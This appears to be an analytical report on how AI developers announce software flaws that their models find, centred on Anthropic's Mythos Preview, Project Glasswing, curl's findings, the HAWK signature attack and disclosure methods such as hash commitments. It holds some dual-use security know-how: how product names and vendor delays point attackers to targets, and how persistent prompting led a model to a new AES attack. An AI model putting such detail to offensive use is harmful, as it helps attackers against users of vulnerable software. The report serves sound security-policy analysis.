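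To isolate the effect of an announcement, researchers need two groups that had access to the same models at the same prices but received different information. Naming a product comes closest to creating such groups. Suppose Larkfield names three programs in its announcement, and researchers pair them with three similar programs that it doesn't name. They count the flaws that outsiders find in each group per month, before and after. If N is the count for the named programs and U the count for the unnamed ones, the estimated effect of the naming is

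(N_after − N_before) − (U_after − U_before).

If N rises from 4 to 13 and U from 5 to 9, N has risen by 9 and U by 4, so the naming accounts for 5 extra flaws a month. Better models and lower prices should raise both counts, so the subtraction removes their effect. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have risen by the same amount, which is doubtful if Larkfield chose its programs because they were famous. It would also understate the effect of naming if people who read about Quillpage went on to search other document viewers.

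Researchers could do this for FreeBSD, OpenBSD and FFmpeg with public records, using other operating systems and video decoders for comparison. Epoch AI's count and the British and Japanese figures had no such comparison group. The best substitute so far is AISLE's search of FreeBSD, because it took place before GPT-5.5 came out, AISLE already had the tools it needed, and the company says why it looked. A single case like this can show that an announcement redirected a search, but not how often that happens.

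The effect of the existence proof is much harder to isolate, because everyone heard it on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Interviews with rival developers could help, as they did when Cottier asked developers about GPT-3. A company's budget records would show whether it approved its flaw-finding work before or after 7 April, and whether it then increased the funding. Attackers won't share their records, but investigators who seize a group's messages could look for the same dates.

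Anthropic could run another test with data that only it has. It has records of thousands of flaws that it hasn't made public, including the date it found each one. Other people will report some of the same flaws. If they began finding them faster in the days after 7 April, before any stronger public model came out, the news would be the most likely reason, whereas a rise only when new models arrived would point to the models. The test would cover a short period, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within the month, and most of the matching reports would come from defenders, because attackers don't report what they find. Anthropic would need to disclose only how many of the flaws others had found and when, without revealing any unpatched flaw.

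## What announcements give defenders and the public

Defenders also started working after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and their work is easier to track than attackers' because much of it ends in a public record. It is harder to tell how much of that work depended on the announcement. Anthropic could have given the same companies the model without telling anyone else, and at first it did. Anthropic says many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April.

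### Money, partners and repairs

Project Glasswing began with eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations. In June, Tolomia reported that Anthropic was expanding the program to roughly 200 partners (*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026). Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In August, it announced a further $35 million in credits for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

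Nearly all of this support is credits for Anthropic's own models. Donations make up about 3 per cent of the total once the $100 million in credits promised at the launch is included. Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting repairs, but people still have to read the reports, and too few are available to do it. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the view of curl's lead developer. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and checking them took up nearly all of Stenberg's working time. He wanted the companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but didn't expect them to. He dates the increase in reports to about March, so the Mythos announcement didn't start it, though it may have added to it.

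Companies that could repair their own code moved faster than open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. In its May update, Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow its reporting.

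Critics have since judged all of Project Glasswing by its open-source figures. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented that number as the result of the whole project. That can't be right, because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. The ledger leaves out fixes that partners make quietly in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

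The ledger also seems to undercount open-source repairs. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in it between early September and early November, while the patch count on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Even that increase is small compared with the nearly 12,000 possible flaws Anthropic added in those two months.

Slow reporting is also risky. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found at least some of these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting, and an attacker could have done the same.

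### Access or publicity?

Epoch AI's count of severe flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations is the broadest evidence that defenders did more. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. In a later count, Epoch AI put June at more than 3.5 times the highest month before the announcement. The June figure uses a different baseline, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier two, but the rise clearly lasted into a third month.

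Publicity could have contributed by persuading companies to look harder for flaws, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but access to the model probably mattered more. Nine of the 21 organisations are launch partners of Project Glasswing or, like GitHub, VMware and Linux, belong to or have close ties to one. A tenth, Mozilla, had also tested the model. These organisations had a new tool and a reason to spend heavily on using it. Many partners had started weeks before the announcement, and a flaw usually enters the public record some time after its discovery, so part of April's increase must come from searches that began before the public had heard of Mythos.

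Comparing partners with non-partners would help to settle the question. If disclosures by Adobe and SAP, say, had risen as steeply as those by Microsoft and Cisco, publicity or better public models would be the likelier cause. But Epoch AI's totals combine the two groups, and outsiders can't reliably separate them because Anthropic named only eleven of its 50 or so original partners.

There is some evidence of an effect on companies that had no access. Anthropic says Project Glasswing spurred many other organisations to scan their own code with public models. In three weeks, customers of its new product Claude Security used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 28 times the number of severe open-source flaws patched by then, largely because companies were repairing their own code. But some of these customers would have bought a new scanning product anyway.

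If access was the main reason partners could make repairs, they would have made most of them under a much quieter launch. The announcement itself mainly helped everyone else, who could act only on what they read.

### What a warning lets people do

Within weeks, financial regulators in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia were discussing Mythos. Retail Banker International cites press reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with bank executives in April. It adds that British regulators were in urgent contact with the National Cyber Security Centre. iTnews' *ASIC, APRA among regulators monitoring Anthropic's Mythos* describes similar activity in Asia.

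Australia's financial regulator, APRA, named Mythos in a letter to the industries it supervises and warned that such models would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators* covers the European Central Bank's demand for written plans, the strictest response.

| Authority | What it did | Connection with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Met senior bank executives | Press reports link the meeting to Mythos |
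| South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service | Met security officials from financial firms | Met to review risks related to Mythos |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Planned a taskforce with private companies | The taskforce covers AI-driven cyber risks in general |
| Singapore's Cyber Security Agency | Issued an advisory on 15 April | Described comparable risks without naming Mythos |
| APRA | Wrote to the industries it supervises | Named Mythos, but drew its findings from a review in late 2025 |
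| ECB | Told 110 banks to submit plans by 31 October | Concerned advanced AI in general |

These decisions show that the news reached people with authority over banks, but meetings improve security only if banks then make changes. Only the ECB set a deadline for specific work. Linklaters, a law firm, notes that the ECB also wants banks to identify where they rely on other companies' software, which would help them act quickly when a supplier announces a flaw. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's letter sensible for highlighting the issue but distanced Britain from its approach.

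The warnings came with familiar advice to install updates promptly, control access, and keep good logs. Anthropic acknowledges that its own recommendations aren't new. The announcement therefore helped banks mainly by adding urgency. A security manager who had asked for faster patching for years could now point to a letter from the regulator, much as GPT-3 helped the engineers at DeepMind who wanted to build a larger model.

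Warnings about a particular product let defenders act more precisely. In October, website owners took their sites offline until they had patched PHP. A bank reading the Mythos announcement could not tell which software to patch or take offline, because Anthropic had withheld the names of nearly all the affected products.

Private briefings could have replaced part of the public warning. Anthropic was already talking to US officials before the launch, and could also have spoken to the regulators in Seoul, Hong Kong and Frankfurt. But the news would probably have spread if it had tried to brief every bank, hospital and software supplier that might need to patch faster. The PHP embargo failed even though it included only close to 100 vendors.

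### The case for letting outsiders check

Public claims also let outsiders test whether a company is right. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published ten days after the announcement, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported how often its contractors agreed with the model about a flaw's severity, but not how often the model flagged sound code, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the showcased flaws were typical or had been picked out from many false alarms.

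Schneier and Lie also worried about which software the programme covered. Language models do best on material like their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and Anthropic's partners make that kind of software. Medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks resemble that data less. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing expertise, while defenders who know it had no access to the model. They argued that fifty companies can't replace the knowledge of the whole research community.

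Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but they didn't ask Anthropic to release the model to everyone. Publishing performance figures is the easiest of these to defend, since a false-alarm rate helps the public judge a claim without helping an attacker find flaws. The case for wider access is less clear, because each additional laboratory makes it more likely that somebody will misuse or leak the model. Specialists in medical devices, for example, would need to find enough flaws to justify that risk.

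Government testing met part of this demand. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview also finished the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system.

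The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and fewer security tools than many real ones. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The tests did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of flaws in real software.

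A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes results of 6 successes in 10 attempts on the company network and 3 in 10 on the industrial system. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons had used a weaker version than the one partners received on 7 April. Further checking therefore supported Anthropic, and sceptics who had used those comparisons to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had underestimated it.

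### What curl's maintainers found

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted for curl, but the access never arrived. Some weeks later, someone who already had access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code instead and sent the maintainers a report, which they received on 6 May.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better.

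Curl was a hard test because earlier tools had already found the easy flaws. AISLE, quoted by SecurityWeek, said that those remaining are in old and easily forgotten parts of the code. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22 flaws, and that the maintainers had brought it forward because one of them was "rather significant". Some of the 22 may have entered the code after May, but the single Mythos scan missed any that were already there, so its short list reflects the limits of one scan as much as the quality of curl.

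Curl's maintainers then joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. On 5 November it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had itself rated as low in severity. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| Verdict of curl's maintainers | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

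These numbers help explain why Anthropic and its critics describe the same work so differently. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard, which curl had recently made stricter. On Anthropic's dashboard, outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2 per cent of findings as valid. That is close to 91 per cent, but the two rates don't measure the same thing, because the dashboard's figure covers other projects and its findings had passed through human review. Anthropic says its rate also includes real flaws that others had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, and it recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

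Claude's severity ratings also need correction. Garrity found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Outsiders could make this comparison only because Anthropic had published the ledger, and they did so without revealing an unpatched flaw.

### HAWK, a weakness nobody was using

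In July 2026 Anthropic published a working attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signature schemes are used to prove that a message comes from its claimed sender. The US standards institute, NIST, was considering HAWK as a standard, but nobody had deployed it, so publishing the attack put no users at risk.

HAWK starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and hides it with a secret transformation. An attacker has to recover that transformation or an equivalent one. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the dimension of the attacker's problem, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The work took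 about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

The expected work of attacking HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attacks, fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's code recovers a HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a large server and does not work on other versions.

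Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, because enlarging the keys enough to restore its security would have made it too inefficient to compete. No one had to install a patch, so there was no period when attackers could exploit unpatched systems. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the result was extremely easy to verify, since anyone could run the code and check that it recovered a key. He also thought the timing was nearly ideal, because the world is still choosing its next generation of standards.

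Someone else might soon have found the weakness in HAWK anyway. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. The university adds that a human reached similar results later that week. If that person hadn't yet seen Anthropic's attack, this is another case of rediscovery; otherwise, it may show how much a published result helps.

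Publication still had one lasting drawback, because it showed readers that a language model could weaken a serious cryptographic design by applying known tools more thoroughly than people had. That knowledge is just as useful to someone studying a system already in use. Anthropic also described a second search, for a faster attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. In its first runs, the model stopped after concluding that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher then insisted that it look for new ideas, and it found one within days. Anthropic published the prompts, and knowing that this persistence worked may change how long others keep a model working, as well as whether they start.

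### Who else gains from an announcement

Stenberg called the Mythos launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called it "a fantastic PR move". It complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims until people assumed Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier considered that false. Epoch AI's review partly supports him. It found no clear evidence of how large an advance Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, but strong evidence of a large advance at exploiting them, which Anthropic had also claimed.

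Anthropic had a commercial interest in the announcement. Its partners would pay for the model once their credits ran out, Claude Security was on the market within weeks, and any company that needs investors benefits from appearing to lead its field. These interests don't make the claims untrue, but they probably influenced which facts came first. The number of severe flaws and the most impressive examples, published on the first day, appeal to customers and investors, but they also help convince rivals and attackers that the capability exists. The first substantial figures on false alarms came in May, although releasing them earlier would have helped the public without harming defenders.

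Anthropic said it went public to give defenders an early start, because it expected similar models to spread soon, possibly to developers less committed to using them safely. The free release of GLM-5.3 has since borne out the prediction that similar models would spread soon. Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

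Press reports also gave limited computing capacity as a reason for the restriction. Both explanations may be true, and later events are consistent with either. By August Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which made a model of this class widely available while blocking security work that could help attackers. Anthropic's safeguards had improved by then, but the company had also had months to add capacity.

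A company's explanation for restricting access to a model affects what rivals and attackers learn. Calling the model too dangerous to release gives sceptical readers a strong reason to believe that AI hacking works. The company could restrict access just as tightly, and reveal much less, by saying it lacks the computing capacity to serve every customer.

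## Ways to announce a finding while revealing less

A company can warn users or claim credit for a finding and still choose how much else to publish. The least detailed notices in regular use come from Google's Project Zero, which has publicly listed its reports of unfixed flaws since July 2025.

### Naming the product and nothing else

The early notices in Project Zero's Reporting Transparency trial give only the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. According to The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting*, the first six entries covered two flaws in Windows, one in a Dolby decoder and three in BigWave, apparently an internal Google product. Google also kept the details of Big Sleep's first batch of findings confidential, though Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*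 named FFmpeg and ImageMagick among the affected programs.

Willis, who announced the trial, expected some extra public attention to unfixed flaws but denied that the notices would help attackers. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on vendors but feared that a notice without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its findings reduce confidence in competitors' products.

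Evidence since then partly counters the charge of bias. Google took 199 to 201 days to fix the three BigWave flaws, more than twice its own deadline. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed six overdue, unfixed reports, five of which concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products. The missing severity rating is harder to remedy, because a rating would also show attackers which flaws are most worth looking for. Readers can assume every entry is fairly serious, because the team reports only flaws that substantially affect security.

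There is little sign that the notices have sped up repairs. Project Zero gives resolution times for 37 of its 2025 reports, and vendors resolved about two-thirds of those within 90 days, compared with 85 per cent in the decade before the trial. However, the 2025 sample is small and the mix of products has changed.

Willis mainly wanted to expose a different delay, between a supplier's fix and its arrival on users' devices. The tracker has a column for the first date a user's device was protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports resolved in 2026. Most of the known dates are for products such as Windows, whose makers send updates straight to users. In one 2025 entry that does show this delay, Samsung fixed a flaw in its image codecs on 7 October, and the first phone known to have the fix got it three weeks later.

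### When searching a named product is cheap

Chainguard found one of the PHP2Shell flaws in one night after a private hint that named only the product. Google Project Zero's view that a product's name alone is of little use to attackers was easier to believe when searching for a flaw took an expert several weeks.

Notices that name the affected product matter most to people who can search only a few products at a time, because an attacker who has the resources to search everything at once hardly needs the name.

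Naming a smaller product also gives more away. An attacker told only "Windows" or "Linux kernel" still has an enormous amount of code to search, but the November list also named libhevc and openh264, which are single video codecs. Searching a small amount of code can be cheap; the clearbluejar experiments covered about 50 files for $12 in total. Of the 44 unfixed reports still within their deadlines, 39 concerned code that handles images or video, so attackers could also learn from the list which class of software to target, although experienced ones already knew that such code is fragile.

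The dates also show attackers where a newly found flaw is likely to stay usable for longer. In 2026 the developers of FreeType, a font library, resolved each of four reports within four days, while Samsung's mobile division took 36 to 77 days to resolve eight flaws in its codecs. Google's argument still holds for a name as broad as "Windows", but it is no longer reliable for a small component with a slow vendor.

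Project Zero has since accepted that attackers are more likely to find the same flaws. Silvanovich (2026) wrote in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that a flaw reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

Google responded by shortening the secrecy period. Under the new policy, called "Full X", the team publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has also ended the grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

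Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the early notices, and neither it nor Silvanovich's post revisits whether a product's name helps attackers. A shorter deadline would limit any such help, because the name is most useful to attackers while the flaw is secret and unfixed. But vendors resolved only 3 of the 37 reports from 2025 within 30 days. Of the 57 reports from 2026 that they had resolved by early November, they resolved 19 within 30 days, and that share overstates their speed because the slowest cases are still open. Vendors told Project Zero that shortening the deadline immediately could expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible.

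*Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that other organisations are also moving to 30 days. Anthropic will replace its 90-day deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress.

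### Hash commitments, step by step

Larkfield could make a hash commitment to its report on the Quillpage flaw as follows:

1. It writes the report, m: "Quillpage's font decoder copies data into memory without checking that it fits."
2. It adds a long random string, r, and saves both in one file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function, H, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The result is h = H(m, r), which might begin 5e1c09.
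4. It publishes h and keeps the file secret.
5. Once Quillpage has a patch, Larkfield publishes the file. Anyone can apply the same formula and check that the result is h.

The random string r prevents guessing. Without it, an attacker could write a standard sentence for each combination of 200 products and 1,000 types of mistake, hash all 200,000 sentences in about a second on a laptop, and look for a match. If r has 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try up to 2^128 strings for every sentence, which is impossible in practice.

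Larkfield can't swap in a different report later, because it would need two files with the same hash. For a good hash function with a 224-bit output, finding such a pair takes around 2^112 attempts.

The commitment therefore proves that Larkfield had this exact file by the day it published h. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that an AI found it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their April post on Mythos Preview that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty".

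That post contained 15 hashes made with SHA-3, a standard function. Some covered a report and others a working exploit. A few pairs covered the same flaw, so the hashes represented fewer than 15 of the thousands of flaws Anthropic claimed. The researchers promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Outsiders couldn't tell when most of the documents were due because the post didn't give the reporting dates.

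A hash reveals nothing by itself, but Anthropic put a label beside each one. The labels included a lock-screen bypass on a smartphone, exploit chains for web browsers and flaws in cryptography libraries. A reader could take some of these as hints about where to search. Larkfield could avoid this by publishing only the hash, but then the announcement would impress few people.

Anthropic has since used the technique on a much larger scale, and its public ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that each hash covers a structured file with the project's name, the flaw's location, a technical description and a fingerprint of the demonstration code. It mentions no random string, but nobody could realistically guess both the long description and the fingerprint, so the contents should stay secret.

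The dates are weaker evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first appeared in the ledger. A hash proves possession only from the day outsiders could see the hash. They have to trust Anthropic about any earlier date, unless an independent archive or timestamping service recorded the hash at the time.

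Publishing many hashes creates another way to mislead. Larkfield could commit to 1,000 doubtful reports, reveal the ten that turned out to be correct, and never mention the rest. Anthropic guards against this by never deleting a hash and by marking the ones it withdraws. But if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date. The number of hashes in the ledger can also exceed the number of distinct flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings, mainly because many were duplicates.

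### Letting an outside body check

An outside evaluator can provide evidence of a finding's quality, which a hash does not. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks and published success rates without identifying a flaw in anyone's product. An evaluator could similarly test flaw-finding by planting flaws in private copies of software, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, and reporting how many the system found and how often it raised a false alarm.

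Having an independent body report the finding protects users well, but it does nothing to keep rivals from learning that the method works. A sceptic who discounts a company's own claims has less reason to discount a government laboratory's, so in the investment model, the same result raises p more when an independent body reports it.

Evaluators can also check real findings confidentially. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to review the flaws its models find, but they reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 it had reported by November. It sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unreviewed findings, and it warns on its dashboard that these may include false positives.

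Hashes and an audit together would give the public better evidence than either alone. Suppose an auditor with no stake in the result picks 100 hashes at random from the ledger, Anthropic shows the auditor those 100 files in private, and 90 describe real flaws. The auditor could then publish, with 95 per cent confidence, that roughly 83 to 94 per cent of all the files in the ledger describe real flaws. Because the hashes were public before the draw, Anthropic couldn't replace weak reports with better ones. The auditor would learn the details of up to 100 unpatched flaws, which is a risk, but a much smaller one than publishing them.

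### Totals without product names

A total is the easiest of these claims to publish and among the hardest to check. In its April announcement, Anthropic extrapolated from the 198 reports its contractors had reviewed to estimate how many of the thousands of severe flaws it had found were critical. On the same day, the head of its security research team told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). A reader skimming the news could easily confuse this claim about what the model could find with the number of flaws already found.

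Announcing only the total number of flaws found gives attackers almost no help, even when the announcement claims that every major operating system is affected. The total shows rival developers that AI can find that many flaws, but how useful this is depends on what they already know. Axios reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. If so, OpenAI learned little from the total.

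### Publishing the method later

A company can announce a result immediately and describe the method months later. Anthropic did this in part. Carlini and colleagues described their scaffold on the first day, but waited for vendors to patch the flaws before explaining how Mythos Preview had attacked most of the other major operating systems.

Waiting for patches also limits what the public sees of a model's abilities. The researchers wrote that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest, so a reader judging Mythos Preview by its published examples would have underestimated it.

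Delaying the release of a method achieves more when the method is hard to guess. Hiding Anthropic's scaffold would have gained little, because it was simple and the results came mostly from the model's own ability. A less obvious trick, such as the insistence on new ideas that led the model to a faster attack on shortened AES, might have stayed private for longer. But defenders can't use the method during the delay, and open-weight models are six to seven months behind at building exploits, so a delay of more than about half a year probably protects very little.

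### Private briefings

A private briefing can include everything, because the company chooses who hears it. The partners in Project Glasswing first worked under confidentiality agreements at their own request, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman cited in Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens*. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic later loosened the terms to let partners share information with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public.

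Anthropic was under pressure to let Project Glasswing partners share Mythos findings outside the programme. Some US lawmakers worried that limits on sharing would hinder defence, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about it. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been privately asking for the same change and that British banks received their own briefing.

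A leak becomes more likely as a company briefs more people. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that nobody leaks is about 90 per cent with ten recipients, but only 37 per cent with a hundred. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because of this risk, and because it has seen sharing arrangements slow down patches and apply inconsistent rules about whom to include. Its public notices partly replace private briefings by giving every affected company the same few facts at the same time.

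### Waiting for the vendor's consent

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) gives vendors the most control over timing. A security engineer checks each finding before OpenAI reports it privately, and the company usually publishes only after the vendor or maintainer agrees. It doesn't commit to a fixed timeline. It can publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond, or the law requires disclosure. It may also pass information to government agencies such as CISA.

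OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) justifies the open-ended timeline by predicting that AI will find more flaws, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to repair. Google and Anthropic have concluded from the same increase that vendors must work faster. OpenAI's approach suits a volunteer maintainer who is making an honest effort, but it puts little pressure on one who isn't. It also assumes that the flaw will stay secret during a long repair, which is becoming harder to defend.

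### What each form gives away

None of these forms hides the fact that AI can find such flaws. OpenAI's post introducing its policy of discretion mentioned that its systems had already uncovered zero-days in other people's software. The post gave no product, number or method, but it still revealed that AI could find them. Even a private report can reveal this to the maintainer, because Anthropic labels its AI-discovered findings as such. A briefing can keep the news from the public only as long as every recipient stays quiet.

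| Form | Existence proof | Method | Location | Cost | Details of the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice, as in Reporting Transparency | Yes, if readers know that an AI found the flaw | No | Product | No | Not until the deadline |
| Hash commitment | Claimed at once, supported when the file is opened | No | Only through labels, until the file is opened | No | When the file is opened |
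| Outside evaluation | Yes, and more convincing than the company's own claim | In outline at most | No, if the test uses planted flaws or simulated networks | Sometimes | No |
| Total without product names | Yes, but hard to check | No | Broad categories at most | No | No |
| Result now, method later | Yes | After the delay | Publisher's choice | Publisher's choice | Publisher's choice |
| Private briefing | To recipients, and to others if it leaks | To recipients, if included | To recipients | To recipients, if included | To recipients, if included |
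| Publication with the vendor's consent | Yes, if the company mentions its findings or takes credit | No | Usually after consent | No | Usually after consent |
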